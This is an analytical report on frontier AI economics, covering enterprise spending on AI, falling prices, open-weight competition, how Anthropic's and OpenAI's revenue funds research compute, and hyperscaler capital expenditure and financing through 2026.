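Spending is even more lopsided across firms. The payments company Ramp tracks AI purchases by more than 70,000 businesses, counting subscriptions, tokens and rented chips. TechInformed reports that the top 1% of adopters spent a median of $7,401 per employee per month, compared with $12 at the median adopter. The top 10% spent roughly $650 in July, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*. At that monthly rate, the median firm in the top 1% spends about $89,000 a year per employee, about the size of a salary. Some of these firms are probably AI start-ups that buy tokens to run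 the products they sell, so their spending depends on finding customers of their own.

The Atlanta Fed (2026) surveyed firms on how much they expected to spend on AI over the year. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, and the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Ramp's median of $12 a month is $144 a year, so both payment records and firms' own forecasts show that half of businesses spend very little. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend the most, at $3,470 per employee, up 74% from 2025.

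### Falling prices

AI developers keep making the same work cheaper. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer with a fixed list of tasks would pay Anthropic about 40% less, so customers would have to find about 67% more tasks worth doing for revenue to stay level.

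So far, new demand has more than made up for price cuts. The cuts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, only about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. These figures may understate the problem, since Opus 5.5 was still the newest model in late October and the third-quarter accounts may include little of its effect.

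Prices at the frontier sometimes go up. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 in April at twice the price of GPT-5.4, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6, after adjusting for a change in how it splits text into tokens. He thinks the companies could raise prices because coding agents had given them a product that businesses would pay heavily for. A developer can therefore keep its average price up as old capabilities get cheaper, if it keeps releasing models that customers will pay extra for.

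A lab can also lose revenue without losing a customer. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while its Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10. A firm that switches a job from Fable to Sonnet because Sonnet is good enough pays 80% less per token but still counts as an Anthropic customer.

### Cheaper models from elsewhere

Open-weight models are a bigger threat, because the frontier developer may get no revenue when customers use them. Anyone can download one and run it on their own machines, or pay a hosting company to run it. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

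Cursor was reportedly one of Anthropic's two largest customers, and about a year later it was offering its own coding model, Composer 2.5, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sacra argues that open weights give coding companies more control over their costs while letting them keep the relationship with the customer. Firms worried about sending data to China can use Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 through Fireworks, a US company that hosts it on American servers and keeps no customer data. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

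The evidence that customers use cheap models heavily is better than the evidence that they have moved their spending away from expensive ones. In one week of August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter cautions that tokens don't translate directly into spending.

Ramp's economists have gone back and forth on this. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* recalls an earlier warning that the rising use of cheaper models and "mediocre adoption" of Anthropic's Fable 5 threatened companies that rely on growing sales of frontier models. In the new data, 43.8% of US businesses paid Anthropic in August, slightly more than in July, while overall AI adoption slowed. The August figure isn't very reassuring, because a firm that moved nine-tenths of its tokens to Kimi but kept one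 Claude subscription would still count as paying Anthropic.

Some of Anthropic's heavy users may be using its models to build competing ones. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic would lose that revenue by closing the accounts, but it may lose more later if it keeps them open.

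Some of the money that leaves Anthropic goes to other frontier developers. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with a legal product, according to Sacra.

If customers began to leave, contracts would slow them only a little. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices in return for multi-year minimum commitments that they can't cancel. By the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or between two and three months of sales at the third quarter's pace.

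### Do heavy users get their money's worth?

Heavy spending will last only if the spenders benefit from it, and surveys of returns are not encouraging. Bain, a consulting firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", with 40% reporting cost savings from AI below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment.

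I would not expect anything else from the typical firm, given what it spends.

A business that pays $12 a month per employee is buying one subscription for every two or three people, and no plausible tool at that price would have a visible effect on company-wide productivity. Both surveys rely on managers' reports, and neither links a firm's answers to its AI spending.

Bain's figure is also compatible with a high return on AI, since a saving of less than 10% can still be many times what the AI cost. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. If AI saved such a firm 1% of its expenses, the saving would be more than ten times its payments to Anthropic.

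Customers' spending is better evidence about the heavy users. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which excludes individual subscribers, was about 900% in September 2026. This means that its existing business customers were together spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, which would be unlikely if they found the tools useless.

But some heavy users may not have been tracking their spending. An AI consultant told Axios that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. This is one consultant's anecdote, but even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Firms that are still experimenting will accept a poor return for a year or so before questioning the expense. A study comparing the heaviest spenders' finances before and after they adopted AI with those of similar firms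 that didn't would help show whether they will renew.

### Does adoption have to broaden?

One argument that revenue growth must come increasingly from customers who spend little today is that the largest customers have limited room to spend more. Anthropic's five largest customers pay it an average of about $2.2 billion a year each. If their spending grew ninefold again, each would pay about $20 billion a year, which very few companies in the world could afford for any purpose.

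The budgets that AI companies sell into are also limited. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software, according to the analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes to show how much room is left. Two more triplings would take OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue from about $131 billion in October to nearly 80% of that sum. Further growth would have to come from money that firms now spend on other things, mostly wages, and most firms have yet to see AI replace much of that spending.

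PitchBook warns of a nearer danger, that demand for AI coding tools could level off before other uses grow large enough to replace it. The number of programmers is limited, and most of their largest employers have already started using these tools.

Frontier revenue could keep growing while most firms spend almost nothing, if each new capability creates its own heavy users. You and Bye suggest that the next thresholds after coding agents might be AI that can take on large projects or automate white-collar work more broadly. Each would start with a small group of heavy users, much as coding did.

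Anthropic's early figures suggest that office agents are gaining users faster than coding agents did, but not yet that those users will spend as much as programmers. The company told investors that adoption of Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks released in January 2026, had outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. But users who don't code still cost their employers less than $75 a month. At that price, Anthropic would need at least 75 million of them to match its third-quarter revenue, whereas it would need fewer than 4 million people who spent as much as its heaviest coders.

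Light and heavy users are also less separate than the dispute implies. The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year grew from about 20 at the end of 2023 to more than 950 in September 2025 and 11,900 a year later. Together with the ninefold growth in existing customers' spending, this suggests that many of 2026's heavy users were light users in 2025. Anthropic seems to agree, since it counts free users' computing as a sales and marketing expense and tells investors that free access builds habits people later take to work.

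If so, broad adoption matters to frontier budgets mainly because it supplies future heavy users. A firm with a few subscriptions contributes almost nothing to the next training run, but it has already approved the supplier and trained some staff, so it can increase its spending a hundredfold within months when a model arrives that does something it needs. A slowdown in new adopters might then do little harm to revenue at first but more a year or two later, when a more capable model is released and fewer firms are ready to use it heavily.

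## How does revenue become compute for the next model?

A customer's payment reaches the next model only after the developer has met its other costs. It has to run the model the customer is using, pay its staff and cover the expense of selling. What remains can go to research compute, and investors or savings can add to it:

research compute = revenue − cost of serving customers − staff and other costs + outside capital + cash drawn down

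This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any developer in any period and doesn't show what caused what, but it lists everything that can make up for a fall in revenue. The last term is negative when a developer saves. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion more in May, according to Sacra. Its operations were already bringing in more cash than they used, so that money went into its reserves.

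The identity is in cash, which company accounts don't track exactly. Accounts count shares given to staff as a cost, though no cash leaves the company. They also spread the price of a purchased chip over several years, although the company pays at the start. The second difference has been small for Anthropic because it mostly rents its computing. It spent only $482 million on long-lived assets in the first half of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), but it has begun to buy some of its own chips.

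### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, made it possible to fill in the identity for a frontier developer. In the six months to June, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers (its cost of revenue).

Kahn describes $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research, but Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense for all purposes was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion must therefore include something besides computing, most likely researchers' pay.

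If the whole cost of revenue was computing, about $6.5 billion of the $8.945 billion was left for everything else, including the computing that free users consumed, which Anthropic counts as a marketing expense. Research compute was then at most about $6.5 billion. It could have been a little higher only if part of the cost of revenue was not computing.

Total operating expenses were roughly $17 billion, of which the other costs made up about $4.9 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) instead breaks the same total down by type of expense, including $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships.

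Now suppose that customers had spent 20% less, that serving them had cost 20% less, and that Anthropic had kept every other cost the same:

| First half of 2026, $ billion | Reported | With 20% less revenue and serving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 13.0 |
| Cost of serving customers | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| Research, including staff | −9.7 | −9.7 |
| Left after research | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Other costs | −4.9 | −4.9 |
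| Operating result | −0.7 | −3.5 |

A 20% fall in revenue removes two-thirds of the margin left after research. Serving costs are so small relative to sales that cutting them offsets little of the loss. If Anthropic had already committed to pay for the serving capacity, it would save nothing on serving, and the margin would be $0.9 billion.

To keep its operating loss at $0.7 billion, Anthropic would have had to cut $2.8 billion of spending. Taking all of that from research compute would reduce research compute by around 43%, which implies an elasticity of research compute to revenue of about 2. A developer with no cash reserves and no willing investors would therefore see its research compute fall about twice as fast as its sales in percentage terms. Actual cuts to research compute would be smaller, because payments to cloud companies that resell Claude would shrink along with sales, and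 managers could reduce hiring or marketing.

But Anthropic has savings, which Tully puts at $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after the May fundraising. That is enough to cover a $2.8 billion gap every six months for about two decades. The share sale it was planning would add to that, since the new shares alone were worth at least $56 billion at the prices in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The gap would grow, though, because Anthropic's long-term computing contracts oblige it to spend far more in later years.

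Anthropic made an operating loss for the half-year, but excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, it had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, which Franzen notes was partly due to when customers paid and when Anthropic paid its suppliers. That timing helps while sales are growing quickly, but a developer can't rely on it from one half-year to the next.

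Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion since it began and still has $131 billion. On those figures, it has used up a net $10 billion or so of outside capital.

### Customers have only recently begun to pay for research

The same test would have given a very different result a year earlier. Anthropic's cost of revenue rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the earlier period, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Serving customers used almost nine-tenths of revenue, leaving only about $0.1 billion for everything else, including research, so investors paid for nearly all of those other expenses.

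By the first half of 2026, serving took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. Sales had grown fourteenfold, and the money left after serving had grown about a hundredfold, to $13.9 billion. Some of the improvement came from a lower computing cost per token. R&D World reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on running its models (the share of revenue left after paying to run them) at more than 70% in May 2026, up from 38%. SemiAnalysis later put the margin on one model, Opus 4.8, above 85%.

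As Anthropic's sales have grown, its research compute has come to depend less on investors and much more on revenue. In the first half of 2025, sales contributed almost nothing to research, so a 20% revenue shortfall would have had almost no effect on it. In 2026, a 20% shortfall would cut research funding by $2.8 billion.

A company growing as fast as Anthropic can have a bad quarter even when its sales rise. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin. If revenue had been 20% lower, it would still have been 17% higher than in the second quarter, but the missing $3.4 billion would have turned the adjusted profit into a loss because Anthropic had arranged its computing for higher sales.

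### OpenAI's budget depends on investors

OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that treats the figures as reported rather than filed. They come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified. The operating loss was $20.92 billion, about twice the net outside capital that Anthropic has used since its founding.

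Microsoft received close to half of the $34 billion and also supplied some of the outside capital in OpenAI's version of the identity. A decision by Microsoft could therefore change both OpenAI's supply of money and its supply of chips.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That was about 50% more than in the second quarter, but the adjusted operating loss still grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the same investor documents. Including that pay, the loss was $13.5 billion.

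OpenAI's costs for the quarter were therefore about $23.5 billion. Customers covered 43% of that, compared with 38% in 2025. Revenue and spending had both grown sharply, so the dependence on outside money hardly changed. 金融界 notes that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, since stock-based pay uses no cash. Without stock-based pay, customers covered 48% of third-quarter costs.

Compute explains much of the gap. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. A full year of revenue at the third quarter's pace would be $40 billion, $10 billion less than the compute spending alone.

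A 20% cut in OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would remove $2 billion, equal to 9% of its costs. At Anthropic, the same cut to first-half revenue would equal 19% of costs. By this measure OpenAI's research is less exposed to a fall in customer revenue, but only while investors keep covering more than half of its costs. At its actual first-half revenue, Anthropic could roughly break even by cutting research spending by a tenth. OpenAI would need far deeper cuts, and would have to make them quickly if investors stopped funding it.

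OpenAI records some cloud sales net of the partner's share, which makes its percentage margin look worse than it would under Anthropic's accounting method. This difference in accounting can't explain a gap this wide.

### Google and Meta pay from search and advertising

Google DeepMind doesn't have to cover its costs with its own revenue. Its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of $132 billion on $403 billion of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), mostly from businesses that predate chatbots. That profit is more than two and a half times OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Even with no revenue from Gemini, Google's family of AI models, Alphabet could have afforded a research budget as large as OpenAI's.

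A parent company's money counts as outside capital in the identity, though no outside investor has to agree to it. Meta is in a similar position with its advertising income.

Researchers at Google and Meta have to share chips with the rest of their companies, though. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also sells Gemini to companies. DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as video recommendation. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including running Gemini for users, used slightly under half of Google's total, and it isn't clear that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

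Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of it for frontier AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta has since shifted towards frontier AI and begun renting from other cloud companies, so the frontier share has probably risen.

These divisions weaken the connection between AI sales and research but don't remove it. Compute used to recommend advertisements earns money immediately, so a frontier project that has disappointed for two years might lose chips to it even when the company is doing well. A weak advertising market could also reduce funding for research while AI products are selling strongly. The revenue that funds research at Google DeepMind or Meta may have little to do with the adoption of AI models.

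The parent companies' profits are also limited. Epoch AI reports that capital expenditure now takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the buildout. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Because Alphabet is so profitable, it can borrow or sell shares more easily than a developer that loses money, but its existing businesses can no longer comfortably fund its plans.

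### When customers need the researchers' chips

In the identity, more revenue always means more money for research. But money takes time to become computing capacity, and in the meantime customers and researchers compete for the chips the developer already has, so rapid adoption can slow research in the short run.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, with 70 for research and 30 for customers, and its suppliers can't deliver any more for six months. Demand then rises by half. Serving everyone takes 45 units and leaves 55 for research, a cut of about a fifth. (This assumes that the same chips suit both jobs, which is only roughly true.)

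With a gross margin of 70%, each unit of compute used for serving brings in enough revenue to buy about 3.3 units, so the 15 extra units bring in enough to buy 50. If the developer spends half of that revenue on research compute, research gets 25 more units once suppliers can deliver them and ends up with 80, more than it started with. With a margin of 38%, the 15 units bring in only enough to buy 24, so spending half adds 12 and research stays at 67. The rise in Anthropic's margins that SemiAnalysis estimated would be enough to turn the lasting loss of research compute in this example into a gain.

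High margins also make it more tempting to use compute for serving customers instead of research. When customers are waiting, a dollar of compute kept for research means giving up $3.30 of immediate sales at a 70% margin, compared with $1.60 at 38%. A company that needs to impress investors before a share sale might well choose to serve customers, which would delay its next model.

A developer can avoid cutting research by limiting how much each customer uses, raising prices until demand falls, or paying above the usual rate for chips at short notice. The first two options reduce adoption. The third preserves it but buys less compute for each dollar.

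Anthropic rented computing at short notice on a large scale in the summer of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that, according to the company's amended prospectus, the third-quarter loss was mainly due to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of short-notice computing. This computing cost considerably more than similar capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts, and it made up about half of the quarter's $9.86 billion compute and infrastructure expense.

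The prospectus doesn't give the size of the premium. If it was 30%, about as much as the general price of renting AI chips rose in 2026, the same capacity would have cost around $3.8 billion under long-term contracts. The $1.2 billion difference would be more than Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025.

This scarcity weakened the link between revenue and compute. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third, according to Sacra. Revenue grew 47% between the two quarters, while compute spending grew by more than 75%. Some of the additional spending bought more chips, which may bring in revenue or help produce better models later, so it wasn't all wasted. Nolan attributes the fall in the adjusted operating margin, from 19% to 15%, largely to the more expensive short-term compute.

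Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times sought more computing capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply. A developer in that position can't turn more revenue into compute for its researchers until someone builds more data centres.

Evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI moved chips from research to customers in 2026 is much harder to find, and the accounts for the first half of the year suggest the opposite. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of 2025, of which about $1.0 billion was for paying customers and the other 56% was for research and free users. In the first half of 2026, the share for research and free users was 73%. Epoch AI's breakdown for all of 2025, based on press reports, shows $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for serving them, or 60% for research.

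On these numbers, Anthropic increased its research compute roughly fivefold while its sales rose fourteenfold. It could do this because serving costs grew so slowly. The figures don't prove that researchers got all the chips they wanted. They measure dollars rather than chips, and free users make the remainder harder to interpret. A developer with the same money and fewer customers might also have devoted even more compute to research. The figures end in June, before the rush for short-term capacity.

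The clearest tradeoff between uses of compute came in a deal between two companies. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and that xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 at the end of 2025. xAI thus gave up more than 40% of the computing capacity it had then to a developer with more customers. Demand for Claude has probably slowed experiments at one of the two companies. However, xAI may not be short of capacity for long, since it is expanding Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, and Anthropic may use some of the rented capacity for its own research.

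Google faces a milder version of the same choice. It is an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing, and DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. When Claude's popularity pushes up chip rents, DeepMind's research costs Alphabet more in forgone income, even if Alphabet spends the same amount on it.

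## Can expectations pay for compute before revenue arrives?

Money raised on expectations has paid for much of the compute used for frontier AI for years. OpenAI's customers still cover less than half of its spending, and in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Investors, lenders and the companies themselves, drawing on savings, covered the difference because they expect AI to earn far more later. It is harder to say how long this can continue, because spending now exceeds the cash flow of some of the world's richest companies.

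### Why pay early?

Investors value an asset by everything they expect it to earn over its life, so low sales today don't in themselves prevent investment. Someone who wants a return of 10% a year will pay $100 now for $161 in five years. If the chance of success is only one in four, the payoff has to be $644. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning to defend a $200 billion computing cluster for a leading model in 2030, since AI able to raise productivity across the economy would be worth trillions of dollars. The weakness in this argument is that a developer's investors profit only from what customers pay, and competition could leave most of the benefit with the customers.

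Investors who bet that AI sales would grow have been right so far. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 essay, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would have $20 billion in revenue that year, while other companies, mostly Amazon and Microsoft, would spend about $100 billion on data centres for them. It said annual revenue of more than $400 billion was plausible by the end of the decade. By October 2026, the two developers' combined revenue run rate was about $131 billion, roughly a third of $400 billion.

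Companies also build early because they are afraid of falling behind competitors. In Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm, imagines one company that controls all of AI and knows the technology will matter as much as the internet. Cahn thinks that company would wait for some revenue, see how its cooling systems performed, and change its designs as needed. Real cloud companies can't wait, because if Microsoft buys up the land, the power and the diesel generators, Amazon can't have them. When one company spends more, the others have a reason to match it. Cahn concludes that overbuilding may be "perfectly rational" for companies rich enough to survive large losses.

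Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said much the same to analysts in October 2026. He granted that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". Such a race makes spending depend less on current sales, but it could also cause cuts at one company to spread to others. If Amazon builds partly because Microsoft does, it has less reason to build when Microsoft cuts back.

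The owner of a data centre can often rent it to someone else, as xAI did with Colossus 1. This protects lenders well if a single developer fails, but much less if demand for AI falls everywhere, since every owner would then be looking for tenants at the same time.

### Spending outgrows cash flow

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined plans for 2026 have risen from about $640 billion at the start of the year to $720–740 billion. Eisenhammer (2026) writes in *AI’s race to transform the world before the money runs out* that more cash has flowed into AI than into any previous new technology, including the railways and the internet.

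Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use savings.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
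| Total | 210.2 | −26.1 | 720–740 |

The cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the earnings season. 王 cautions that the companies don't all define these quantities in the same way, so the totals are approximate. Over a full twelve months, the four companies still had $62 billion in combined free cash flow, 70% less than a year earlier.

AI data centres don't explain all of this. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter and built up stocks of its own AI chips, which it has begun selling to other companies. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51 billion of its $79 billion in spending, which also includes robots and satellites. Microsoft looks healthier than the others partly because some outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, so it spent less than planned. Anyone watching capital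 expenditure for signs of throttling could easily mistake such a delay for a loss of confidence.

All the guidance for 2027 points to higher spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta gave no figure, but said it would keep investing aggressively. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts that spending by nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese ones, will rise from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

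If the four largest American spenders spent a trillion dollars, that would be about $270 billion more than in 2026. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by $38 billion, or 29%, in the year to September. If each of the four companies increased its cash flow by the same dollar amount, together they would have about $150 billion more to spend and would need another $120 billion from savings or outside financing.

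### Where the rest comes from

Operating cash still pays for most of the buildout. Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion in operating cash flow over the year to September, against roughly $211 billion of spending on property and equipment, so its existing businesses covered about 80% of that spending. In effect, money from shoppers and ordinary cloud customers is funding Amazon's investment until AI pays off.

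Large companies can borrow the remainder cheaply by selling bonds. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in a quarter when its capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow. The $41.1 billion total was more than four times its $9.1 billion cash shortfall. Some of the money may have gone to dividends or older debts, but some was probably for future bills.

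Private lenders and investors usually fund particular buildings. Meta has arranged to own 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost a combined $41 billion. Its partners put up the other 80%, about $33 billion, and Meta will pay to lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. The partners' money is unlikely to appear in Meta's capital expenditure, so the published totals probably understate how much is being built.

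Selling new shares reduces existing owners' share of the profits. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). Developers with no search engine or advertising business to fund them need shareholders most, which is why Anthropic's public offering in November mattered so much.

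Companies also commit to future spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that hadn't begun. The total is more than five times its capital expenditure for 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that the commitments run past 2031. What Alphabet's managers believed about AI in 2026 will therefore keep affecting its spending even if they change their minds.

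### A circular deal, step by step

The remaining channel is a supplier investing in its own customer. Amazon, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic and sells it computing. The illustration below uses these two companies, with invented amounts and simplified steps.

1. Amazon pays Anthropic $10 billion in cash for new shares.
2. Anthropic agrees to spend $10 billion on AWS computing. AWS adds the sum to its order book.
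3. Amazon buys chips and builds data centres to fill the order, perhaps with borrowed money.
4. Anthropic uses the computing and pays for it. AWS records $10 billion of revenue. At the average AWS operating margin of 39%, about $6.1 billion of that covers costs and $3.9 billion is profit.
5. Anthropic trains a better model and sells shares to new investors at a higher price. Amazon raises the value of its own stake and records a gain, though it hasn't sold anything.

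Amazon has recovered its original cash, spent about $6.1 billion providing the computing, and received shares in exchange. Its accounts include $10 billion of sales, an operating profit and an investment gain, although no customer outside the arrangement has paid anything yet.

The gains can be large. Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion before tax from its investments in Anthropic, and its net income fell a year later mainly because it had no similar gain. Such investments can also lose value. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in other companies in the third quarter of 2026, after gaining $10.73 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

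This arrangement is legitimate. The computing is real, and Amazon may do very well from the shares. The feedback loop depends on whether outside customers eventually pay enough to replace the investors' money, as Anthropic's customers now do.

OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover its costs. In 2025, its costs from Microsoft alone exceeded its entire revenue, and Microsoft was also one of its investors.

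The circular deals also overlap. Nvidia supplies chips to Amazon, and Amazon listed Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that had signed new agreements with AWS. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* maps these payments and places a few sources at the top: sales of AI products, private capital, and the profits and borrowing that cloud companies divert into AI. Tracing a payment back to one of those sources is a good way to tell whether it began as a sale to a real user or as an investor's money.

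### What one year's spending has to earn

Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their guidance. Assume that 60% goes on chips and other equipment that lasts five years, that the rest goes on buildings and power supply that last twenty, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. The assets then have to earn this much in their first year:

- $438 billion of equipment ÷ 5 = $87.6 billion of wear
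- $292 billion of buildings ÷ 20 = $14.6 billion of wear
- 10% of $730 billion = $73 billion for investors

That comes to about $175 billion, before power and staff. The charge falls as the assets wear out, because investors have less money tied up in them. If the companies paid in equal instalments, like a mortgage, the charge would be about $150 billion a year for the first five years and $34 billion a year for the next fifteen.

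The answer depends heavily on how long chips stay useful. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally last six years, and a six-year life would lower the first-year charge to about $161 billion. If better chips made the old ones obsolete after three years, the charge would be $234 billion.

If the companies spent $730 billion every year, the charges from each year's spending would add up, reaching about $775 billion by the fifth year. They plan to spend more than $730 billion in 2027.

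If power, staff and other running costs take 30 cents of each dollar of cloud revenue, a cloud company needs $250 billion of sales to cover the first-year charge. Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that ratio, frontier developers would need to earn about $430 billion if they rented all the computing. That figure is closer to a ceiling because they won't rent all of it. Meta uses much of its capacity to choose advertisements, and Amazon's customers also need ordinary storage and databases.

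Adding the $250 billion to the $430 billion would count the same money twice. If a firm pays Anthropic $172 for tokens, Anthropic might pay $100 of that to Amazon. Anthropic would report $172 in revenue and Amazon would report $100, so an estimate of "AI revenue" that adds them would reach $272, although the customer spent only $172.

Published estimates of AI revenue vary widely. *reconciling enterprise ai revenue 2025*, which compares estimates from Menlo Ventures and the research firms IDC and Gartner, finds that the figures measure different things and so don't contradict each other. *AI Capex Arms Race* uses a rough estimate of $40–60 billion for direct AI revenue in 2025, against about $300 billion of AI capital expenditure.

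OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $131 billion in October 2026 is a better figure to compare with the $430 billion. It excludes Google's and Microsoft's own AI products and whatever AI adds to Meta's advertising sales.

Cloud revenue is a more encouraging comparison. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure together took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. That is already most of the $175 billion, but it also has to cover power and staff, and it includes Google's new chip sales and services unrelated to AI.

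### The $600 billion question

In September 2023, Cahn asked where the revenue was that would pay for the industry's chips, and Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* updated the answer in 2024. The method doubles Nvidia's annual revenue from AI chips, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. It then doubles the result, because the companies that rent the computing need a gross margin of about 50%. Nvidia's $50 billion in 2023 therefore required $200 billion of sales to final customers, and by mid-2024 the requirement had risen to $600 billion.

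Cahn subtracted generous guesses about what technology companies might earn from AI, including $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. That left a shortfall of $125 billion in 2023 and $500 billion in 2024. OpenAI, which had by far the most AI revenue, was then earning $3.4 billion a year.

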